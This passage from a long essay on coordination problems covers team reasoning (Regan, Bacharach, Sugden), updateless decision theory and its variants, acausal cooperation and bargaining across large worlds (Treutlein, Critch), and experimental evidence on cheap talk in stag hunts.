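4. Work out the best plan for the co-operators, given what the others do.
5. Do your part in that plan.

Suppose Poof is selfish and won't push. Whiff then has nobody to co-operate with, and the best plan for a group of one is not to push, which gives 6. Whiff has satisfied the theory, but Poof hasn't. If both are willing to co-operate and each recognizes that the other is, the best plan is for both to push, which gives 10.

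Pushing isn't enough to satisfy the theory. Both men might be selfish and push because each wrongly thinks it will benefit him. Or Poof might mean well but believe that the best plan is for him to push alone. If Whiff predicts this and pushes too, they get 10, but only by luck. Poof might also mean well, understand the payoffs and still not push, because he wrongly thinks Whiff is selfish. Regan concluded that co-operators need true beliefs about the payoffs, each other's motives, each other's beliefs, and so on, potentially without end. He thought it was enough for them to get the first few levels right and have no false beliefs at the higher ones.

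Regan saw two difficulties with the second step. First, if Whiff and Poof could each correctly treat the other as a non-co-operator, neither would push, both would satisfy the theory, and the outcome would again be worth 6. To deal with this, he constructed a formal procedure and set out to prove that it takes a finite number of steps, isn't circular, and leads everyone who successfully follows it to identify all the others who do, and no one else. Second, if Whiff had to know that Poof was going to push before counting him as a co-operator, he would already know enough to choose his best reply, and wouldn't need a new theory. Regan answered that Whiff needs to know only that Poof will act on whatever plan Poof concludes is best for the co-operators.

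The word "successfully" matters because Regan's result shows that a theory can require agents to recognize each other without contradicting itself, but doesn't give two strangers in separate rooms the information they would need to do it.

### How do I know that you are reasoning for the team?

In *The logic of team reasoning* (2003), Sugden made team reasoning conditional. Individuals endorse a principle under which they act as team members only if they are assured that the others endorse it too. He argued that they can have this assurance even if nobody has a duty to reason for the team. In later work he emphasized existing practices, which can lead people to expect team reasoning from each other.

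But if Ann's assurance is ordinary evidence about Ben, she may seem to be predicting what he will do and choosing her best reply. Roth (2014), in *Team reasoning and shared intention*, argues that team reasoning is distinct from individual reasoning only if the belief that others are team reasoners can be rational without being based on evidence. That would be hard to accept, since we don't usually think people are entitled to beliefs about strangers without evidence.

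Team reasoning may remain distinct from best-reply reasoning even if both players rely on evidence about each other. If Ann has evidence that Ben reasons for the team, she has reason to think he is asking what they should do, rather than what he should do. In Hi-Lo, she will then choose High whether she reasons for the team or looks for her best reply. But if she looks for her best reply, she can predict Ben's choice only because he reaches it without predicting hers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence gives a best-reply reasoner a reason to defect, while a team reasoner will cooperate.

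Bacharach had a method for players who are unsure about each other, which he called *circumspect team reasoning*. Each player reasons for the team with probability ω (omega), independently of the other, and otherwise does something else. The team reasoners look for the best instruction to give to whichever players turn out to be reasoning for the team. In Hi-Lo, suppose that anyone who isn't doing so chooses Low. If the instruction is High, both players follow it with probability ω² and get 2 each. With probability (1 − ω)² neither does, and they get 1 each. Otherwise they miss and get nothing. If the instruction is Low, they always get 1 each, so High is the better instruction when

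$$2\omega^2 + (1-\omega)^2 > 1, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \omega > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

| Chance that each player reasons for the team | Value of the instruction "High" | Value of the instruction "Low" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.07 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.63 | 1 |

For Whiff and Poof, if a man who isn't reasoning for the team never pushes, the threshold is 3/4.

The best-reply threshold in Hi-Lo was only 1/3 because it concerns whether one agent would gain by deviating from an instruction, rather than which instruction is best for the pair. Suppose ω is 50 per cent and the instruction is High. Ann expects Ben to choose High half the time, so following the instruction is worth 1 to her and ignoring it is worth 0.5. She has no reason to deviate, but she would also have no reason to deviate from an instruction to choose Low, and the pair does better with that instruction.

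These values apply before anyone knows who is reasoning for the team, but Ann knows that she is. If she compares the two instructions using this knowledge, High is worth 2ω and Low is worth 1, so the threshold falls to 1/2. When ω is 60 per cent, she must therefore ignore this knowledge to follow the team's best instruction, much as an updateless agent ranks policies by the beliefs it held before it observed anything.

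The threshold also depends on how players who aren't reasoning for the team choose. If they choose at random, High is the best instruction for any ω above zero.

Bacharach's method therefore needs a probability, ω, which the simple version didn't. In his account, whether Ben reasons for the team depends on whether Ben sees the game as a problem for the two of them, not on what he expects Ann to choose. Ann could therefore estimate ω from psychology, and Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) report in *Testing team reasoning* that group identification is related to coordination. The estimate is harder on Sugden's conditional version, because Ben reasons for the team only if he has assurance about Ann, so she also has to estimate what assurance he has.

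### What if several plans are equally good?

The travellers choosing between St Pancras and Marylebone face a tie if they rank only the joint plans. A team can break the tie by also ranking rules for choosing a station, much as Gauthier's travellers did, and the best rule is to go to the busier one. Salience then has a role that doesn't depend on predictions, which partly answers Gilbert's objection. Sugden reads Schelling's players as already reasoning in the plural when they looked for a common clue.

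Sometimes an outsider can supply the clue. In Hayward's example, an adviser picks one of two equally good options at random and announces it to both agents. This doesn't make the option any better, but both agents now know that it stands out. Without an adviser, they have to notice the same clue, and team reasoning can't guarantee that they will.

Ties between plans are worse when the members have to do different things. In Regan's altered game, the total is 3 if both men push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. The two best plans are therefore for only Whiff to push or for only Poof to push. If nothing distinguishes the two men, the team can only give them the same instruction, which may be to push with some probability *x*. The expected total is then 3*x*² + 8*x*(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 0.8. That gives them 3.2 on average, slightly more than the 3 they would get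 if both always pushed.

Whiff and Poof could get 4 by using their names to decide who pushes, but only if both used the same rule. Suppose the one named first pushes. Poof comes first alphabetically, but Whiff comes first in the usual order, "Whiff and Poof". If Whiff goes by the alphabet and Poof by the usual order, neither pushes and they get nothing.

### Why should an individual ask the team's question?

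According to Colombo and Guala, Hurley later answered that people can rationally choose whether to act as individuals or as members of a group. Ann would first decide to think as part of a team and then conclude that she should choose High. But joining the team benefits her only if Ben joins too, so her first decision is another coordination problem. Looking for a best reply leaves her stuck as before, and she can't get out by asking what would be best for the two of them, because that is already reasoning as part of the team.

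Bacharach and Sugden, in different ways, deny that joining a team is a matter of rational choice. For Bacharach, the way a situation is presented can make a person see it as a problem for "us", and rationality applies only after that. Any account of rational choice has to start with some agent whose goals count. Best-reply theorists start with the individual, and they don't usually argue for this either. One point in their favour is that Ann controls her own acts, while a team controls its members only through what each decides to do.

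In a paper on moral versions of Hi-Lo, Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen argue that people who appeal to a cooperative stance risk describing a different situation from the original one (summarized in Campbell and Torpman 2024, *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change*). In the new situation, they think, the argument must appeal to an agent's actual influence on others, not merely to possible influence, and even then the agent may not have to take the stance if doing so has realistic drawbacks. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to have solved Whiff and Poof's problem without adding anything to it. Regan didn't claim this, since he had proved that a theory must require more than the right act.

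Hayward thinks the individual's question and the team's question are equally basic. He imagines Henry, an altruist who asks a charity-advice organization how to do the most good. It tells him that political reform would be exceptionally valuable but is unlikely to succeed, so he should earn money and give it away. Many of his talented peers get the same advice and are also convinced. Henry then realizes that reform is unlikely mainly because people like him have decided not to pursue it. If they had all pursued it, they would probably have succeeded and done more good.

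Whiff and Poof pushed in their original game because each treated the other as equally likely to push or not. The same kind of assumption doesn't help Henry. Reform needs a great many people and will fail if only half of them join. Anyone who expects only half to join should therefore give to charity, and they all end up with the worse result.

Team reasons favour reform, but following them is a mistake if too few others do. Hayward infers that a reason can be the best one to follow in two senses. It may be the best for a group of moral agents to follow together, or the best for one agent to follow given what she can predict about everyone else. Someone might object that only the second sense matters, since we have to act in the world as it is. Hayward replies that what moral people will do depends partly on what they have reason to do, so we can't predict their actions without first answering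 some questions about reasons.

Hayward accepts that this leaves Henry without a clear answer. The two kinds of reason agree only if people cooperate by default, because each person can then predict that the others will do their part. He thinks it takes social and political work to make cooperation the default: organizing people, encouraging solidarity and penalizing those who take advantage of the rest.

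Regan claimed to have reconciled what morality asks of individuals with what it asks of groups, and he has a good case when co-operators recognize each other. Henry can't tell how many of his peers are co-operators. His problem looks more like missing information than a conflict between two basic kinds of reason. Hayward would reply that the information doesn't exist yet, because Henry's peers are still deciding and are waiting for the same information. This reply is good if they are all like Henry, but weaker if many have already decided.

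### Doing without the team

Colombo and Guala try to show that High is rational even for players who think as individuals. Each player wants to maximize her own payoff, and the best way for both to do so is for both to choose High. A rational player chooses the best means to her goals, and it is common knowledge that both players are rational in this sense. So each should choose High.

A best-reply theorist will object, as the footballer did, that the best means is a *pair* of acts and each player can perform only one of them. Colombo and Guala answer with their Principle of Relevant Information, which says that a decision-maker should use all the information relevant to her problem and ignore the rest. Thinking about each other's beliefs doesn't help the players choose in Hi-Lo, so they should ignore those beliefs and reason only from the payoffs.

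Even if Ann can't work out what Ben will do, his choice is relevant to hers, because if she learned that he was about to choose Low, she should choose Low too. The principle is more plausible as advice to a player who knows only that her partner is rational and has to choose anyway.

Their argument also covers fewer games than Bacharach's, because it applies only when one equilibrium is better for every player than every other outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, players who reason this way will defect, as best-reply reasoners do. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. No outcome is best for both, so the argument doesn't apply.

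The stag hunt does meet the condition, since hunting stag together gives each hunter 9 and no other outcome gives either of them more than 8. A hunter who ignored his partner's beliefs would hunt stag. But with Aumann's numbers, that is the better choice only if his partner is more than 7/8 likely to hunt stag too. Ignoring a partner's beliefs is therefore much riskier here than in Hi-Lo, where the threshold was 1/3.

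## Whether correlated decisions produce coordination

Suppose the acausal view is right, and Ann's decision bears on the decision of anyone who reasons as she does. This would help a lot in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players who are bound to make the same choice do best by cooperating. But many coordination problems require the players to make different choices, and players who reason alike can fail because they make the same one.

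### Twenty players and one telegram

In Hofstadter's Platonia dilemma, an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends him a telegram within 48 hours, provided that exactly one telegram arrives. The players don't know who the others are, may not try to find out, and may not share the prize afterwards.

If all twenty reason alike and reach a definite answer, either twenty telegrams arrive or none do, and nobody wins. They do better if each rolls a die and sends a telegram with some probability *p*. The chance that exactly one of them sends is

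$$20\,p\,(1-p)^{19}$$

because any of the twenty could be the sender, and the other nineteen must then hold back. The slope of this expression is 20(1 − *p*)¹⁸(1 − 20*p*), which is zero when *p* is 1/20, so that is the best probability to use. The chance of success is then 0.95¹⁹, or about 37.7 per cent. There is a 35.8 per cent chance that nobody sends and a 26.4 per cent chance that two or more do.

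Each player has just under a 2 per cent chance of winning the billion, which Hofstadter pointed out is a lot better than nothing. But if the players were numbered from 1 to 20, and all followed the rule that only player 1 sends, one of them would win every time. Stronger correlation wouldn't guarantee a winner, since the calculation already assumes that all twenty reason in exactly the same way.

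Hofstadter considered the objection that a player who should hold back according to her roll might as well send anyway. If the other nineteen keep to the plan, there is a 37.7 per cent chance that none of them sends, so cheating raises her chance of winning the billion dollars from zero to 37.7 per cent. But every other player with a bad roll is in the same position, and if they all reason as she does, they will all send. Hofstadter replied that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. In his view, a player chooses a rule for responding to the roll and must judge it as a rule.

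### Two copies with different numbers

Wei Dai found that his original version of updateless decision theory went wrong because it chose acts one at a time instead of choosing a rule. He showed this with a game in which someone copies Ann and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing otherwise.

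These copies have an advantage over the Platonia players, because their numbers differ and they could use the numbers to decide who does what. But an agent using version 1 of the theory, usually called UDT1, may fail to do so. As McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out, a UDT1 agent that receives the input *X* gives each possible output *Y* the value

$$EU_X(Y) = \sum_E M(X,Y,E)\,U(E)$$

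Here *E* is a possible history of the world and *U* is its value. *M*, the agent's "mathematical intuition", is the probability of that history if the agent's algorithm returns *Y* when it receives *X*.

To put a value on A, the copy with the number 1 must therefore judge what the other copy will do if she chooses A. There are two simple possibilities:

- Her choosing A implies that the other copy chooses A. By symmetry, her choosing B implies that the other chooses B. Both options are then worth nothing.
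- Her choosing A implies that the other copy chooses B, and her choosing B implies that the other chooses A. Both options are then worth $10, so she may as well take A. But the other copy can reason in the same way and take A too, and they get nothing.

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, assigns values to whole policies. The value of a policy *f* is

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

In this game there are four policies:

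| Policy | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A for 1, B for 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B for 1, A for 2 | B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. The copies must choose the same one, because they have the same code, including the same method of breaking ties, and the calculation doesn't use their numbers. Each copy then looks up her own number and takes the action the policy assigns to it.

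The repair takes a lot of computation in more complicated problems. Suppose that at each of ten steps an agent sees one of two things and then takes one of two actions. It could face any of 2,046 situations when it acts, so it has 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies to compare, a number with 616 digits.

### Was the repair needed?

Most people would solve Dai's game by pairing 1 with A and 2 with B. Some readers proposed this, but it relies on alphabetical order, and Dai was asking whether the correlation between the copies' decisions was enough by itself.

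A better defence of UDT1 is that the theory doesn't specify where *M* comes from, so a designer could supply a good one. Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will take B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will take A. Then copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B, and they win. A critic called this cheating, because a designer who can choose *M* freely can make the agent do anything, including the worst thing possible.

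The defender then proposed three conditions on *M* that don't mention the right answer. The agent must be certain what follows from each of its options, right about what follows from the option it takes, and right about what would have happened if someone had changed only its output. In Dai's game, every *M* that meets these conditions leads the copies to win.

This is correct, but it makes UDT1 work by giving up the influence the theory was supposed to use. Under such an *M*, copy 1 thinks copy 2 will take B no matter what copy 1 does, so she is choosing a best reply to a correct expectation. The conditions also allow two versions of *M*, one for each way of choosing differently, and don't determine which one both copies will have. They don't guarantee a good result either. If one way of choosing differently paid $20 and the other $10, two copies certain of the $10 arrangement would still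 meet all three conditions.

### Slepnev's two button games

Copies can therefore reach no equilibrium or the wrong one. Vladimir Slepnev separated these problems with two games in the discussion of his post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*. In both, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2.

In the first game, Hi-Lo, Alice and Bob get $100 each if both press button 1 and $200 each if both press button 2. The game has two equilibria, but Slepnev thought UDT1 was good enough to handle it. Alice and Bob have received the same information, so an agent that chooses an act for everyone in its position chooses button 2 for both of them.

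In the second game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may or may not be the same. If both obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Both obeying is the only equilibrium, so the players don't have to choose between equilibria. But Slepnev argued that UDT1 can't reach it.

He was thinking of an agent that acts only on what it can prove. If the experimenter tells Alice to press button 1, she looks for a proof that everyone who hears this instruction will win a specific amount by obeying it. She won't find one, because Bob may have heard the other instruction, and her winnings depend on how he responds. A UDT1.1 agent can consider the policy "press whichever button you are told to" and prove that it is worth $500.

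A causal decision theorist would obey in this game, because obeying earns $500 rather than $100 if the other player obeys, and $100 rather than nothing if he doesn't. An agent using UDT1 has trouble because it tries to work out what its act implies about the other player before it values the act, and here it can't.

Slepnev's critic in the discussion replied that a UDT1 agent that estimated probabilities instead of requiring proofs would obey too, unless it thought that obeying made the other player less likely to obey. The critic was also less impressed by UDT1's success in the first game. UDT1 succeeds there if we assume that Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated in the right way, but nothing in the theory ensures that an agent will believe they are.

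Slepnev had made a larger claim in the post itself, arguing that if all the players in a game value its outcomes identically, everyone using UDT is a Nash equilibrium with the highest possible expected payoff. He concluded that a player can use UDT without assuming that the others do. A reader objected that using UDT may be a mistake if the others have settled on something else. Slepnev accepted that it would be better to say a player is *justified in assuming* that the others use it, and admitted that he kept changing his mind about the idea.

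The reader was right, since nobody gains by abandoning any equilibrium alone, including Low–Low. Slepnev also described a version for agents who aren't copies, in which each follows the simplest equilibrium that is best for everyone. This rule is close to Gauthier's Principle of Coordination, and Sugden's objection to that principle also applies here.

Slepnev deliberately left out the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gains by cheating, so he thought that cooperating safely would require detailed proofs about the other player's mind. He thought players with identical interests could cooperate without such proofs because they have no reason to cheat.

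### The same game with the labels swapped

Suppose Ann and an exact copy of her each name heads or tails, and win if they name the same one. Any reason that leads Ann to say heads, however arbitrary, will lead her copy to say it too, so they always win. If they instead win only by naming different sides, they always lose. They could each toss a coin and win half the time, but if the copies and their surroundings are so alike that the coins also land the same way, they will still always lose.

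Two copies always win one of these games and always lose the other, yet the second game is just the first with one player's labels swapped. If "heads" means tails and "tails" means heads for one copy, then two copies who say the same word make different choices. Game theorists normally treat two such games as the same, because renaming an option doesn't change what anyone can achieve.

Exact copies are certain to produce the same word or the same hand movement, but they win only if the same word from both players is a winning combination, and their similarity has no effect on whether it is. Suppose Ann and her copy are playing the matching game, and she thinks there is a probability *s* that someone has swapped her copy's labels. Whichever word she says, she wins with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is one half, she is no more likely to win with a perfect copy than by tossing a coin.

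Real copies would rarely be in exactly the same situation, and any difference between them might help them coordinate. If one has the number 1 and the other the number 2, they can use UDT1.1 as in Dai's game. But the same difference weakens the original argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, because the copy who sees a 1 could defect while the copy who sees a 2 cooperates. UDT1.1 deals with this by having both copies choose a single policy that covers both numbers, so they share a policy but may act differently.

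An outside signal can also break the symmetry, as a traffic light does by showing two drivers different colours. The light works because both drivers already take red to mean stop.

### Partners with different code

Dai's repair is straightforward only for agents with the same code and preferences. Suppose two different programmers wrote the agents, and the agents receive a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2. The agent whose suit comes first could take A, but clubs come first alphabetically, while spades rank highest in bridge and people often list them first. An agent doesn't know which order its partner will use, or whether its partner has either order in mind.

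Ann can still do better than chance if she picks the order that she thinks most people would find obvious. Let *c* be the probability that her partner follows the same order for the same reason, and suppose that otherwise the partner is equally likely to use either order. They then win with probability

$$c + \frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1+c}{2}$$

This is more than half if *c* is above zero. But *c* is high when the two agents share a culture or habits, so they are coordinating through shared salience. Two agents who reason in much the same way might still have learned different orders.

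Different preferences make matters worse, even for agents who are otherwise identical. Dai gave this example:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both players want to avoid matching, but each would prefer to be the one who plays D. If they reason alike, each plays D with the same probability *p* and expects a payoff of 9*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 2.25, when *p* is one half. Both would prefer either of the unequal outcomes, since even the player who plays C would get 4. Dai saw no principled way to choose between them.

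### Which compromise?

Agents who cooperate across a large universe, as Oesterheld proposed, have the same problem with many more options. Each must decide how much of its effort to devote to the others' values. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem, although the agents never bargain with each other.

In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each cares about what happens in both places. Every unit that either of them spends on Alice's values is worth 1 to her. Bob's values have diminishing returns in each place, so that *r* units spent there are worth √(2*r*) to him. If each spends everything on their own values, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16. They can both do better if each spends a little on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's:

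| Spent on Bob's values by each | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12.0 | 3.46 |
| 1.85 | 11.3 | 3.85 |
| 2.2 | 10.6 | 4.20 |

Alice and Bob both prefer any row of the table to no cooperation, but Alice likes the first row best and Bob likes the last. Correlation might make each of them sure that the other is willing to cooperate, but it doesn't determine which row to choose.

Oesterheld had suggested that everyone should maximize a weighted sum of all the cooperators' values. Treutlein proved that this is right in one respect. If the agents' contributions add up and the trade-offs between values are smooth, the agents must all use the *same* weights or they will waste some possible gains. For example, suppose that at the margin Alice can produce 2 units of value for Bob by giving up 1 of her own, while Bob can produce only 1 unit for Alice for each unit he gives up. If Alice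 gives up 1 unit and Bob gives up 1.5, each ends up half a unit better off. Such improvements remain possible until both trade off the two values at the same rate.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. One proposal is to rescale everyone's values so that they vary equally over the possible outcomes, and then add them up. Treutlein objected that this can leave a cooperator worse off than no cooperation would. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit to gain player 2 3 units, and player 2 can do nothing more for player 1. The two players' values already vary equally, so under the rule player 1 makes the sacrifice and ends up at −1 instead of 0. One could reply that she should have agreed to the rule before she knew which player she was. Treutlein answered that even then she would have some beliefs about her likely position, and the rule would have to benefit her given those beliefs.

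He preferred the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without a deal. For Alice and Bob, this is the middle row. He thought this solution could be a focal point for agents across the universe, since it follows from a few plausible axioms and is simple enough for many of them to discover.

One rival to the Nash solution is the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each player the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Suppose three agents have one unit to divide, and two of them have identical values. Kalai–Smorodinsky assigns half the unit to the shared values and half to the third agent's. The Nash solution assigns two-thirds to the shared values, because the product of the three agents' gains, *x* × *x* × (1 − *x*), is highest when *x* is 2/3. Treutlein thought the Nash solution was fairer in this case. He also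 noted that Google Scholar searches found more than ten times as many papers about it, though he conceded this might be partly because it came first and has a more famous name.

The number of papers is good evidence about which solution economists on Earth will think of, but weak evidence about which one anyone else will think of. If some cooperators use one solution and some use the other, they will generally weight each other's values differently, and Treutlein's theorem implies that they will then lose some of the gains.

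Even agents who agree on a solution may not know what each should do to reach it. In another of Treutlein's examples, each of two agents can produce any pair of payoffs that adds up to 1, even if one of the payoffs is negative. The Nash solution gives each agent a total of 1. They can reach it if each produces half a unit for itself and half for the other, but also if each produces 2 for itself and −1 for the other. If one agent splits evenly and the other produces 2 for itself and −1 for the first, their totals are −0.5 and 2.5, and the first is worse off than if neither had done anything. Treutlein thought such cases would be very rare in practice, and that the even split would stand out anyway.

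He also considered Spohn's dependency equilibria, which allow one player's act to be evidence about another's. He extended a result of Spohn's to show that any outcome everyone prefers to a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Every row of Alice and Bob's table therefore qualifies, as does every other way of dividing the gains that leaves both better off, so the concept can't be used to choose between them.

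Treutlein doubts that agents can work out how their decisions are correlated before they choose. If Alice knew how likely Bob was to adopt each compromise given that she adopted it, she could pick the best one for her. But Bob's choice depends on what he infers from Alice's, and she is trying to make the same inference about him, so each has to make some choices while still working out the probabilities. This is the same regress of expectations, with conditional probabilities in place of unconditional ones, and it is a serious problem for the acausal view as a guide to action.

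### Partners who cannot find each other

So far, Alice has known that Bob exists and what he values. Agents in distant parts of the universe would know neither, and this makes cooperation less worthwhile. Take Treutlein's model of two kinds of agent who can divide their resources between both kinds' values, with returns that grow as the square root of what they spend. Let *p* be the probability that any other agent is of the other kind. The Nash solution then has these results:

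| *p* | Share each agent gives to the other kind's values | Gain over no cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gains fall roughly with the square of *p*, because each agent is less likely to meet a partner and less generous to the partners it has. With logarithmic returns, they fall more slowly.

A sceptic can go further and deny that Alice has any idea which partners to consider. There are far more possible agents than she could examine one by one, and they could want almost anything. If she imagines a civilization that would reward her for leaving an apple in a certain place, she can just as easily imagine one that would punish her for it. Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite, has the same problem, since many possible gods would make incompatible demands.

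Andrew Critch, who has worked on the mathematics of such agreements, replies first that agents don't need to simulate each other in detail, because they can reason about each other with proofs. Proofs can avoid the endless regress that people often picture in acausal trade, where one civilization simulates another that is simulating the first. Critch's main example is Payor's Lemma, which he applies to statements such as "everyone in the group cooperates".

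Call that statement *x*, and write □*x* for "*x* is provable". Suppose each agent follows the rule of cooperating if it can prove that □*x* implies *x*. If all the agents follow this rule and can prove that they do, they will all cooperate:

1. If *x* is true, then "□*x* implies *x*" is true as well, by ordinary logic.
2. So if *x* is provable, "□*x* implies *x*" is provable.
3. By the agents' rule, if "□*x* implies *x*" is provable, then *x* is true.
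4. From steps 2 and 3, □*x* implies *x*.
5. Step 4 is a proof of "□*x* implies *x*", so that statement is provable.
6. From steps 3 and 5, *x* is true.

The proof doesn't require any agent to simulate another or to cooperate first. But step 3 requires the agents to know that everyone in the group follows the rule, and the sceptic thinks they lack that kind of knowledge. The proof also works for other joint plans. If *x* is "both of us choose Low", and both agents use the rule for that statement, the same six steps show that they will choose Low. So Payor's Lemma can help agents carry out a plan, but they need some other way to pick one.

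Critch's second point partly supplies one. He thinks looking for individual trading partners is inefficient, and that agents should ask which norms reflective agents in general would find acceptable. He thinks moral philosophers have long done something like this. His main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting people's consent before entering their homes, or another civilization's consent before visiting its planet. He doesn't claim that everyone obeys such norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and follow them.

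This is a fairly good answer to the problem of the apple. An agent who asks what a very wide range of others would accept can ignore peculiar demands that cancel each other out, and she needn't identify anyone in particular. It helps Alice and Bob less. A norm against trespassing covers what they should leave alone, but they already want to help each other and need to know how to divide 15 units. A more specific norm could settle the division, but the more specific the norm, the less reason they have to think that distant strangers have arrived at the same one.

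## What communication adds

If Alice and Bob could exchange one message, they could settle how to divide their 15 units without a theory of bargaining. Alice could write "1.85 each for your values", and if Bob accepted, both would know which row of the table applied. The message wouldn't change what each division was worth to either of them, which both already knew.

A message can do three things that knowledge of the payoffs does not. It can identify one plan, so that both players have the same one in mind. It can be evidence of what the sender intends to do. It can also make the plan *common knowledge*, so that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. A face-to-face remark usually does all three, but which of them matter depends on the game.

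### Naming a plan

When Ann and Ben must name the same side of a coin, they need little more than a way to settle on one side. Suppose Ann sends Ben the message "heads". If Ben believes she will choose heads, his best reply is to choose heads too. If Ann expects him to believe her, heads is also her best choice. She has no reason to mislead him, because she gains nothing if their choices differ.

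Economists call a message like Ann's *cheap talk*, because sending it doesn't itself change her payoff or bind her to do what she says. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) gives two tests of whether such a message is credible, and Ann's passes both. A message is *self-committing* if the sender would want to carry it out once the other player believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the other player to believe it only when it is true.

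One message can also settle a game in which the players prefer different matches, since the sender can name her favourite and the other player does best to go along. But if both send messages at the same moment and each names their own favourite, they still don't know which match to choose.

Even in the easiest game, communication doesn't guarantee success. Suppose Ben ignores whatever Ann sends, and Ann, knowing this, writes the first word that comes into her head. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, which game theorists call *babbling*. Heller and Kuzmics (2021) point out in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* that communication alone only adds equilibria, because the equilibria of the game without communication remain as babbling equilibria. Regan made much the same point about Mackie's shout on the pavement.

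Heller and Kuzmics rule out babbling by making a stronger assumption. Each of their players privately knows how strongly they prefer left or right, and the players can always talk again and move together to an equilibrium that both like better. In every equilibrium that survives this assumption, the players never miscoordinate, choose the option both prefer if there is one, and reveal which option they prefer but not how strongly. Pedestrians who lean or glance to one side behave roughly like this. So did firms in the American spectrum auctions of 1997, which used the last digits of their bids to show rivals which regions they wanted. But the result depends heavily on the assumption, because players who can move together to a better equilibrium whenever they see one have already solved the problem that Whiff and Poof faced.

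### Would she say it anyway?

In the stag hunt, both hunters already know that hunting the stag together is best. But with Aumann's payoffs, a hunter should go for the stag only if the other is more than 7/8 likely to do the same. She therefore needs a message to give her evidence that the other hunter will go for the stag.

Aumann argued in 1990 that an agreement to hunt stag gives the players no information about what they will do. Suppose Ann tells Ben that she will hunt stag. If she means it, she wants him to hunt stag too. But if she secretly plans to hunt hare, she still wants him to hunt stag, because she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would send the same message either way, so Ben learns nothing about her plan from it.

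The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin took this argument seriously but suspected that talk would work anyway. If Ann says she will hunt stag and expects Ben to believe her, she gets 9 by hunting stag and only 8 by hunting hare. She therefore has a reason to do what she said, which makes her message self-committing, though not self-signalling. Farrell had also suggested that the order of events matters. If Ann has already chosen to hunt hare when she writes her message, she has a motive to lie. If she writes first, she can still take into account that Ben may believe her when she chooses what to hunt.

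Charness tested this in Barcelona with 252 people, nearly all students, who played ten rounds with changing, anonymous partners. In the main version, one player in each pair marked a slip of paper that read "I intend to play", followed by A or B, and then both chose. Two hare hunters got 70 each and two stag hunters got 90 each. If one hunted hare and the other stag, the hare hunter got 80 and the stag hunter got 50, 10 or 0, depending on the session. Hunting stag was therefore the better choice only for a player who was at least 67, 86 or 88 per cent sure that the other would hunt stag too. Other groups played without messages, had the sender choose before writing, or played a prisoner's dilemma with messages.

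| Version | Messages announcing the cooperative act | Players who chose it | Pairs in which both chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | 35% | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message then choice | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice then message | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message then choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

Without messages, 35 per cent of individual choices were for stag, but only 16 per cent of pairs caught one. A one-line written message raised that to 86 per cent, and the size of the risk made little difference. The messages also helped predict what senders would do. Senders who announced stag hunted it 94 per cent of the time, while 4 of the 15 who announced hare hunted stag. This is strong evidence against Aumann's conjecture as a prediction about people.

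The prisoner's dilemma results rule out the simplest explanation, that people feel bound by what they have written. Most senders announced cooperation and then defected, and most receivers didn't believe them. Announcing cooperation in this game isn't self-committing, because even if the receiver believes the message, the sender does better by defecting.

Farrell's point about order also got some support. Of the six groups in which senders chose before writing their messages, two hunted stag in almost every round, two soon gave up on it, and two were still divided after ten rounds. On the most cautious test, which treats each group as a single observation, these groups differed from those in which senders wrote first but not from those that had no messages. Six groups are too few to show that a message written after the choice has no effect.

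Charness describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton with a similar game, in which players were less trusting. Both players sent messages at once, and they announced the cooperative act 81 per cent of the time but chose it only 42 per cent. When Charness used the same payoffs with one-way written messages, 84 per cent of pairs cooperated. He couldn't tell whether the difference came from the two-way messages, the paper slips or what students in each place expected of each other. Aumann was therefore wrong about the players in Barcelona, but he was right that they couldn't have worked out from the payoffs alone that they should believe a message.

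### Telling everyone and telling each

Ben may believe Ann's message and still hesitate if he isn't sure she knows he received it. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses a puzzle to show how much knowing what others know can matter. Two children have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either can prove that she is muddy. Both say no the first time. Each then reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and said yes at once. So the second time, both say yes.

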